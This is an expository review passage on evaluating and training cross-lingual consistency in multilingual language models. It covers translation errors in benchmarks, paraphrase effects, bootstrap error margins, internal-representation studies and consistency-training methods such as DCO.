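*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of five benchmarks into 20 European languages to estimate how much translation errors matter. In one French item, the moral judgment "wrong" was translated as *faux* ("false"). In a Danish item, a question about stopping distance became one about stopping time.

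Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with translation errors, after controlling for whether the model answered the English item correctly and whether the English itself was faulty. The second control matters because a translation can faithfully copy a mistake, as when "terrestrial plants" (an error for "terrestrial planets") became *terrestrische Pflanzen* in German.

The effect on a whole test depends on how many items have errors. If 20% of the items had errors and accuracy on those items fell by 7 points, average accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points. Thellmann and colleagues found that removing the estimated effect hardly changed the ranking of the models. Finding the errors is harder than estimating their effect. Even the best automatic checker, GPT-5.2, had an overlap of only 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the errors that professional translators marked.

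The scoring script has to stay the same when the tester reruns the test with corrected translations. In the maths test that Peter and colleagues corrected, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, but most of the rise came from a new scoring script that could read Bengali numerals. A tester who changed the script and the translations together could easily attribute the whole rise to the corrected translations.

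### Paraphrases within one language

*Same Question, Different Answers* measured how much the answers of 13 models change when only the English wording does, using four datasets and settings meant to give the same output each time. Average accuracy usually differed by 5 points or less between the original questions and the full set of wordings, and never by more than 7.3. For individual questions, the labels given to answers, such as correct or incorrect, were much less stable.

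| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original label differs from the most common one | At least two different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
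| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, using the most common label for each question instead of the original one changed 23.1% of the labels but left accuracy unchanged at 16.9%. As many questions went from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct.

The last column makes the models look less consistent than they are because, like unanimous agreement, it depends on how many answers are compared. Each GSM8K question has about nine wordings. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of getting an unusual label, about 17% of questions would have conflicts, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 15.1%. Some conflicts also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. To compare the effects of wording and language, a tester should use the average rate over pairs of answers, as in the invented split.

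Comparisons between models are more stable than their scores when questions are reworded. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly steady.

None of these experiments changes the language. Sun and colleagues compared the effects of changing the wording and changing the language, using their step-level similarity score for explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each English question with as little of the original wording as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered both English versions and the translations into six languages. For each question, the researchers compared the similarity of the two English explanations with the average similarity between the original English explanation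 and those in the other languages.

| Benchmark | Model | English and English | English and another language | Mean difference per question | Questions where English pair was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | GPT-OSS | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.120 | 49 of 59 |
| MMLU-ProX | DeepSeek | 0.609 | 0.543 | 0.071 | 56 of 68 |
| SciBench | GPT-OSS | 0.695 | 0.562 | 0.136 | 36 of 41 |
| SciBench | DeepSeek | 0.591 | 0.509 | 0.083 | 39 of 47 |
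| StrategyQA | GPT-OSS | 0.615 | 0.575 | 0.041 | 36 of 57 |
| StrategyQA | DeepSeek | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.101 | 56 of 65 |

The two English explanations were closer for 272 of 337 questions, with a mean difference of 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.103). The correction for differences between language pairs favoured the English pair, but by at most 0.024. Changing the language therefore made explanations diverge more than rewording did. Rewording alone still had a large effect, since the two English explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.70.

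The control covered two of the study's six models and used one paraphrase per question. The researchers didn't rerun identical prompts, so they can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. They also paraphrased only the English questions. If explanations vary more within Hindi or Arabic than within English, the 0.090 overstates the effect of changing the language.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested what models know about mythology, wording each question five ways in English and five ways in another language. Results on two wordings correlated more strongly when both were in the same language. To check that this wasn't chance, the study shuffled the language labels on the ten wordings 5,000 times, each time recalculating the gap between same-language and cross-language correlations. For every model, shuffled labels rarely gave a gap as large as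 the real one (p ≤ 0.005), which they would often have done if language made no difference.

"Language" can also mean either the language of the question or the language the model reasons in, which may differ. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the two separately on moral dilemmas. Changing the reasoning language shifted the judgments of nine models by an average of 7.16 percentage points, compared with 3.46 for changing the language of the dilemma. Part of the larger shift may come from length, since the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long.

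### A dispute about wording and probabilities

Researchers also disagree about whether differences in wording undermine comparisons of how well models handle different languages. The dispute is about the probabilities models give to existing texts, not their outputs, and a model can give two wordings very different probabilities but answer both the same way. The dispute still matters for consistency tests, because they also rely on one version of each sentence to represent a language.

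In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were ordinary translations, and two were paraphrases of those translations that changed as much of the wording as possible. They trained small models on European Parliament texts and measured the negative log-likelihood of each sentence, averaged over its tokens. A lower value means the model gives the text a higher probability.

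A sentence counted as inconsistent if its English score fell between the lowest and highest scores of its four German versions, because the choice of German version would then decide which language looked easier. Between 47% and 52% of sentences were inconsistent, depending on the measure and model. If the English score were equally likely to take any of the five ranks, 60% would be, so a single sentence was weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

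Averages over a whole set of sentences were steadier. With separate English and German models, the four German sets scored 6.43 to 6.64 and the English set 6.91, so German always looked easier. Poelman and de Lhoneux then built new sets from the easiest German version of every sentence, the next easiest, and so on. These scored from 5.89 to 7.23, so German looked harder than English in the highest-scoring set. The choice of wording can therefore change the conclusion, but this doesn't show that it often will, since no translator would happen to choose the lowest-scoring version of all 2,000 sentences.

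*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a reply published in August, objects that free paraphrases may carry different information from the original. It repeats the experiment with only the two true translations, and recommends adding up the negative log-likelihood over a sentence instead of averaging it:

sentence score = −Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the ith token. Suppose an English sentence has 10 tokens, its German translation has 20, and both have a total of 40. The average per token is 4 in English and 2 in German, so German looks easier only because the model splits it into more tokens.

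With the summed score, English was easier than every German set, including sets made from the lower-scoring or higher-scoring translation of each sentence. Rankings were unstable with 1 to 100 sentences but settled at around 500. This is good evidence that ordinary differences between translators needn't reverse a comparison, at least for English and German. However, the reply used only two translations, while the reversal it responds to came from four versions. Scores per character and per byte were also stable across the two translations, but they ranked the languages differently, so a stable ranking can still be misleading.

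A consistency test should use hundreds of items and more than one independent translation. Conclusions from single sentences warrant caution.

### Changing the meaning

A model that ignored its input would pass every control so far. Testers therefore also need pairs of inputs that look alike but should get different outputs. For example, "Which country won the 2010 football World Cup?" and the same question about 2014 differ by one digit, but the answers are Spain and Germany.

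Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, studied this problem in older translation systems. They changed the word order of English sentences in 16 ways, such as reversing the sentence or swapping its nouns, and had the systems translate the results into seven languages. They then calculated two BLEU scores:

- Robustness compares the output with the ordinary human translation of the original sentence.
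- Faithfulness compares the output with that human translation after the same change of word order.

Robustness was generally higher for every kind of change and in every language. The systems tended to translate as if the word order had not changed. This is useful if the change is a typing mistake, but not if the writer intends the new order, as in "the man bit the dog".

The two scores don't measure how often the systems got the meaning wrong. Many of the scrambled sentences had no clear meaning, and a good translation of a swapped sentence may need a different word order in the target language, which would lower its faithfulness score. Small changes with a known effect on meaning, such as a different number, an added "not", or a swap of who did what to whom, are better for a consistency test.

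Even then, the change has to affect the right answer. When Tuesday was changed to Thursday in the earlier maths problem, most models still gave the expected number. A tester can check this by having fluent speakers answer both versions.

For each language, the tester should report how often outputs match when the inputs mean the same thing and how often they change when a difference in meaning requires it. If a model gives matching answers to 95% of synonymous questions but changes its answer for only 60% of the pairs that require it, much of its consistency may come from ignoring details.

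### Margins of error

A test in seven languages has 21 language pairs, so 500 questions give 10,500 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, so treating them as independent makes the results look too certain, as with the p-values in the study by Diskind and colleagues.

The solution is to resample whole questions, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats.
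2. For each question drawn, keep all its outputs, including every language, wording and run.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Sun and colleagues used this method and kept each question's language pairs together. They found that step-level similarity depended far more on the question than on the language pair. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-ProX, the score was 0.569 ± 0.007, based on 8,470 comparisons across 431 questions.

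The margin of error widens as the correlation r between comparisons from the same question increases. With m comparisons per question, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. For 21 pairs per question and r = 0.5, that factor is 11. If agreement is 80%, the margin for 10,500 comparisons is then about 2.5 percentage points, instead of 0.8 if they were all independent.

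Resampling language pairs would measure something different, and would measure it poorly because the 21 pairs come from only seven languages and so overlap. A random draw could include Spanish–Hindi three times and leave out Spanish–Arabic.

The tester should use the same resampled questions for both sides of a comparison, whether between two models or between the cross-lingual test and its same-language control. This removes much of the noise from questions that are hard on both sides. If several questions come from one template or reading passage, the tester should resample whole templates or passages instead of individual questions. The resulting margin of error accounts only for the choice of questions, not for how results might differ in languages that weren't tested.

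## What consistency shows about the model itself

Suppose a model's answers agree across languages more than accuracy, chance and wording can explain. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents each meaning once and uses that representation in every language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) writes this idea as two equations:

h(capital of Canada) = h_Ottawa + h_English

h(hoofdstad van Canada) = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

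Here h is the vector that the model computes in one of its layers, and the second phrase is Dutch for the first. Each vector has one part for the fact and another for the language. If the equations hold, the model should still answer "Ottawa" when given a mixture of the two vectors.

Such a model would usually give consistent answers. But consistent answers don't prove that a model works this way, because it could reach them by other routes:

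- It may have learned the fact separately in each language.
- It may work in English internally and translate the result. The languages would then share something, but it would be closer to English than to a neutral representation of meaning.
- It may rely on names. English and Dutch spell "Canada" and "Ottawa" the same way, so one link between these two strings works in both languages.

### Editing a fact in one language

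In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested whether languages share stored facts by changing facts inside models. An edit made in one language should change the answer in the others if the model stores the fact once, but not if it stores separate copies.

Their dataset has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and 7 scripts. They tested models with 7 billion parameters as follows:

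1. For each language, choose 500 facts that the model answers correctly, such as the city where Bach was born.
2. Edit the model's weights so that it gives a false answer of the same type, such as another city.
3. Ask about the same fact in every language, and count how often the false answer appears.
4. Ask about unrelated facts, to check that the edit was specific.

Three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, and on average the models still answered more than 70% of the unrelated questions correctly.

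Edits carried over between languages much less than facts did. For pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM could produce 36% of the facts from one language in the other too, but only 8.4% of the edits carried over. The gap was smaller for languages that share a script, where Mistral's figures were 54.7% and 37.6%. Consistency was higher between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic ones (Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian), but edits carried over more among the Cyrillic ones.

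The experiment is good evidence that consistency and sharing don't always occur together, but weaker evidence about how much models share. An edit may change only how the model gets from one spelling of a name to the fact, so it could fail to change the answer in Hebrew even if the later steps are the same in both languages. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several ways to change an answer, and that their methods mainly target the middle layers. An edit can also spread between languages without any shared meaning, because English and French spell "Bach" and most city names alike, and a new link between two strings would work in both.

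Extra training in a language didn't do much to increase knowledge sharing between languages. A version of Mistral with further pretraining in Hebrew and English answered 18% of the Hebrew questions correctly, about seven times as many as before. But only 6% of the edits made in English also changed its answers in Hebrew, and 10% of those made in Hebrew changed its answers in English.

If a model knew a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, it also knew it in a Latin-script language about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% in the other direction. Ifergan and colleagues suggest that knowledge transfers more strongly from Cyrillic to Latin scripts, but the difference shows only that the models knew more facts in the Latin-script languages. Both percentages have the same numerator, the number of facts known in both languages. The denominator is the number known in the Cyrillic-script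 language for the first percentage and in the Latin-script language for the second.

On average, four of the models answered 42.5% of the questions correctly in at least one language, but 27.6% in their best language. If the models shared knowledge perfectly across languages, accuracy in their best language could therefore rise by about 54% (the abstract's figure of 150% doesn't fit these numbers). Such gaps may occur because a model stores knowledge separately for each language, or because it finds a fact internally but fails to express it in some languages.

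### Where answers diverge inside a model

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for such failures in LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer's vectors to see which words the model would predict from them.

In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English answer fell while the one in the question's language kept rising. This fits a process in which the model first finds the answer and then switches to the language of the question. The switch can fail, as when the model was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada and answered "Toronto" in Chinese, although its middle layers favoured "Ottawa". Inconsistent answers therefore don't prove that a model lacks shared knowledge. A shortcut that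 skipped the computations in the final layers raised both accuracy and consistency, which supports this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also compared the vectors for the same question in different languages. Their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, but every prompt ended with "The answer is:" or a translation, which could raise the similarity of any two prompts' vectors. To check this, they compared questions about the capitals of two different countries, as well as unrelated questions. From layer 12 to layer 28 of LLaMA2, similarity stayed high for the same fact but fell for different facts, so the vectors shared something specific to the fact.

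It is less clear whether the common part is a neutral meaning or English. The words in LLaMA2's middle layers were mostly English, while those in BLOOM's came from several languages that use the Latin script. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text and 31.3% of BLOOM's. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) concludes that models retrieve facts through English-centred steps and then translate them. It finds that a model can fail either by not forming the right English answer or by forming it and then producing a wrong answer in the other language. The logit lens can't settle the question alone because it displays every vector as words, so a neutral concept whose nearest word is English would look the same as an English word.

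Other evidence also has more than one possible explanation. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* used causal tracing, which measures how much each part of a model contributes to an answer, and found that Aya-23-35B handles facts in similar layers whatever the language. The languages could be sharing one copy of each fact, but separate copies could also be in the same layer. Tracking when facts in different languages emerge during training might help show whether the model learns them separately or shares them across languages. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes a study that did this during pretraining.

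Large models may also work differently from small ones. Lim and colleagues used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions to compare the probabilities of the answers in English and in the question's language. In their middle layers, the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models gave higher probabilities to the English answers, while the larger ones gave higher probabilities to those in the question's language. On general-knowledge questions, the more a small Gemma model favoured the question's language, the less consistent its answers in that language were with its answers in the others (a correlation of −0.9). For the largest Gemma model, the correlation was −0.4 and not statistically significant, although it remained strong on a test of commonsense reasoning.

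Lim and colleagues then changed the processing directly. They averaged the difference between a model's vectors for English questions and for their translations, and added this difference while the model answered in the other language. This made small models more accurate and more consistent with English, while subtracting the difference made them less so. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that English-like processing helps small models give consistent answers across languages. In Qwen 2.5 32B, however, adding the difference could raise consistency while lowering accuracy.

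### Mixing languages in one sentence

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and changed only the name, replacing "Paris" with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. They used RankC to compare the model's top predictions for the two versions. The model always completes an English sentence, so a failure to switch into another language for the answer can't explain a disagreement. The test mainly measures whether the model retrieves the same fact from a foreign name as from the English one.

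Names from languages unlike English gave less consistent predictions, especially names in other scripts. Agreement didn't rise steadily through the layers. In the larger Llama model, it recovered in the middle layers and then dropped in the last one. The similarity of the internal vectors followed a different pattern, so Ai and colleagues suggest that similar vectors may be necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

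Another comparison used two similar models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary breaks fewer names into short pieces that several languages share. The second model was still slightly more consistent than the first, so a shared script helps consistency but isn't necessary for it.

In another experiment, the researchers copied some internal values from the all-English version of a statement into the mixed version. This raised consistency in the larger encoder and encoder–decoder models and in the smaller Llama model, but not in the larger one. The copied values therefore influence consistency in some models, but the experiment doesn't identify a mechanism common to all of them.

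### How researchers train for consistency

If consistency depends on representations shared across languages, training that raises the consistency score might create them. But the training could also change the outputs in some simpler way.

Gu and Feng's method, whose pairwise BLEU results appeared earlier, adds two losses, or penalties, to ordinary translation training. The alignment loss works on the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input and produces a vector for each token. For a sentence x and its translation y, Gu and Feng calculate

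distance(x, y) = Σᵢ mᵢ × minⱼ |hᵢ − h′ⱼ|

where hᵢ and h′ⱼ are the token vectors of the two sentences. Each vector in x is matched to its nearest vector in y. The weight mᵢ is the length of hᵢ divided by the total length of all the vectors in x, because important words tend to have longer vectors. The loss is the average of this distance and the one from y to x.

The agreement loss works on predictions:

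1. Take a sentence and its translation, such as "The doctor arrived late" and "Der Arzt kam spät".
2. Mix their words at random, giving for example "The Arzt kam late".
3. Have the model predict each word of the mixture, once after reading the English sentence and once after reading the German one.
4. Penalise differences between the two sets of probabilities.

If the model had to predict the German sentence itself, it could copy the German input, so the comparison with English would be unfair.

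On the TED talks, the average zero-shot BLEU score was 17.01 for the baseline, about 17.6 with the agreement loss, 18.56 with the alignment loss and 18.66 with both. The agreement loss, which directly rewards consistent predictions, improved the score less than the alignment loss did. BLEU for the trained directions fell from 30.62 to 30.52, which Gu and Feng attribute to choosing the final version of the model by its zero-shot results.

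Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Leveraging Cross-lingual Consistency Regularization*, use a simpler method. The model predicts a German sentence twice, once from its English translation and once from the German sentence itself. The training objective is

loss = translation loss + α × KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|y))

where α sets the strength of the second term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

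On the same talks, this raised zero-shot BLEU from 18.60 to 19.88, matching two-step translation through English, while the trained directions stayed at about 31.3. But the baseline of 18.60 was already close to Gu and Feng's best result. Gao and colleagues think this is because they marked the output language differently. If so, a small change in the input format improved zero-shot BLEU about as much as Gu and Feng's two losses did, which shows why experiments should change only one thing at a time.

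They also tested the representations more directly. For each of 3,003 sentences, they looked for the sentence in another language with the most similar encoder vector. Before the extra training, this method found the right translation 81.03% of the time for language pairs that included English, and the training raised that figure by about 15 points. This result is better evidence about the representations than a BLEU score is, although the new training objective indirectly rewards similar vectors.

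### Direct consistency optimization

Liu and colleagues, in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency using all of a model's possible answers. They compare two ways of answering an English question. The model can answer it directly, or someone can translate the question into Spanish, let the model answer, and translate the answer back. Each way gives a distribution, meaning a probability for every possible answer. The model is consistent on that question if

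D(direct ‖ round trip) ≤ ε

and the same holds for the Spanish question. D is a divergence such as KL, and ε is the largest difference that the tester accepts.

Suppose the direct answers are Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 10%, and the round trip gives 70% and 30%. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

The full definition is more lenient. Because translation tends to spread out the answers, the definition allows the tester to sharpen or flatten the round-trip probabilities before comparing them. Raising 0.7 and 0.3 to the power of about 2.6 and rescaling them gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the divergence falls to zero. With only two possible answers, any two distributions that favour the same answer count as perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues measured RankC instead in their experiments, because computing the divergence requires a sum over every possible response.

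Their training method, direct consistency optimization, needs matching questions and candidate answers but no answer key. With equal weights, the ideal result in both languages is the product of the original probabilities:

new probability ∝ probability in English × probability in Spanish

If the model gives Canberra a probability of 90% in English and 70% in Spanish, the new figure is about 95%. But if it gives the wrong answer, Sydney, 90% in English and Canberra 70% in Spanish, the products are 0.27 for Sydney and 0.07 for Canberra. Multiplying favours the answer given with more confidence, even if it is wrong, so Sydney becomes the more likely answer in both languages, at about 79%.

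This usually helps because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B's answer probabilities had an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.98 on questions it got wrong and 0.41 on questions it got right. After the five main models were trained on general-knowledge questions in 12 languages, their RankC rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points, and their average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English and 0.5 to 9.6 points in the other languages. The full set of experiments covered nine models and 26 languages.

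Liu and colleagues varied how strongly each language influenced the other. Their results for English and Swahili show that a higher consistency score can come with worse answers.

| Training | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.37 | | |
| Equal weights | 59.21 | −4.80 | +2.29 |
| English moves towards Swahili | 59.50 | −11.74 | +0.18 |
| Swahili moves towards English | 56.59 | Stable | +4.24 |

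Of the three settings, the one with the highest consistency (RankC) reduced English performance the most, and the one with the lowest improved Swahili performance the most.

### Comparing the training methods

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and data, so Qi and colleagues compared four of them under the same conditions in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Aya-Expanse-8B. INCLINE leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its internal vectors towards those for English while it answers. EN-Align trains the model to prefer its English answer in other languages, while CALM trains it to prefer the majority answer across languages. The fourth method was direct consistency optimization (DCO).

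The table gives the changes for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points, with RankC first and accuracy second. XCSQA is a set of commonsense questions with five options. INCLINE works on one language pair at a time, while the other results come from training on all the languages together.

| Method | BMLAMA | MMMLU | XCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | −3.23 / −2.77 | −0.11 / −0.04 | −0.32 / −0.39 |
| CALM | +2.27 / +2.07 | +2.36 / +1.21 | +0.56 / 0.00 |
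| EN-Align | +20.99 / +18.14 | +1.18 / −0.33 | −1.38 / −13.38 |
| DCO | +15.64 / +14.99 | +8.90 / +2.45 | +10.11 / +5.16 |

DCO raised RankC for every model and test set. EN-Align worked well when the answers were names of people or places, but was unreliable when they were option letters. CALM's gains were small, probably because the majority answer was correct in only 39% to 60% of the training examples, depending on the model and dataset.

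The gains transferred poorly to other tasks. Training on BMLAMA's factual statements hardly changed RankC on MMMLU's multiple-choice questions. Training with DCO on XCSQA, which uses option letters as MMMLU does, raised RankC on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points. Liu and colleagues had found a larger gain of about 11 points on other MMMLU subjects after training on microeconomics alone, but the question format was the same in training and testing. Some of what the models learned may therefore be how to choose between letters rather than facts about the world.

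INCLINE gave the most misleading result. When the researchers fitted it on BMLAMA and tested Aya on MMMLU, RankC rose by 26.50 points, but accuracy fell by 27.19 points, to about chance. Aya had started to answer nearly every question with the same letter.

Ai and colleagues found that models became more consistent when taught which words correspond in translated sentences, or when trained on text that mixes languages. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, helped little. The mixed-language training text closely resembles the mixed-language sentences in their test, so part of the gain from training on it may come from practice with the format.

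### Why a trained score is weaker evidence

Agreement between languages is at least a by-product of how a model works if the model hasn't been trained for consistency. Once training rewards agreement, a high score may show only that the training succeeded, because the model can meet the objective by copying errors from one language to another or by ignoring the question, as well as by sharing correct knowledge.

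Training a model to be consistent can make its mistakes harder to detect even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and Spanish. It is right in both languages on 50, right only in English on 10, right only in Spanish on 10, and wrong in both on 30, so its accuracy is 60% in each. If training makes the answers always agree without changing the accuracy, the model will be right in both languages on 60 questions and wrong in both on 40. Asking again in the other language will then fail to reveal the mistake on ten more questions than before. Something like this may have happened to Gemma3-4B, whose RankC on MMMLU rose by 12.12 points after DCO training on pairs of languages, while its accuracy fell by 0.41.

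Training may also remove differences that ought to exist. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes for an English speaker and no for a Japanese speaker. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DCO on facts that don't vary between languages, then tested it on questions whose right answers do. RankC rose by 4.80 points for English and Chinese, but accuracy changed by at most half a point in either language. Persian accuracy rose by 1.67 points. These results are reassuring, but the test had only 100 questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

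Results were more mixed on open questions about everyday life in different countries. After training, answers usually became more similar across languages, and accuracy mostly changed by no more than about one point. The largest drop in accuracy was 4.28 points, for Gemma3-4B in languages other than English.

A tester can look for these problems with several checks:

- Test languages that the training left out. Gao and colleagues did this with Dutch, which was absent from one of their training sets. Their method raised BLEU for translation from Dutch from 7.5 to 9.3, a real gain but still a poor result.
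- Test other tasks and answer formats. A new subject with the same four letters is not enough.
- Report accuracy for each language, and count the answers that changed from right to wrong. The earlier test that controls for accuracy can then show how much of the extra agreement comes from shared errors.
- Use a measure that played no part in training. After training on rankings of fixed options, for example, a tester could compare the claims in free-text answers. To support a claim about representations, the tester could edit a fact in one language and see whether the change spreads further than it did before training.
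- Include questions that need different answers in different languages, and pairs in which a small change of meaning should change the answer.
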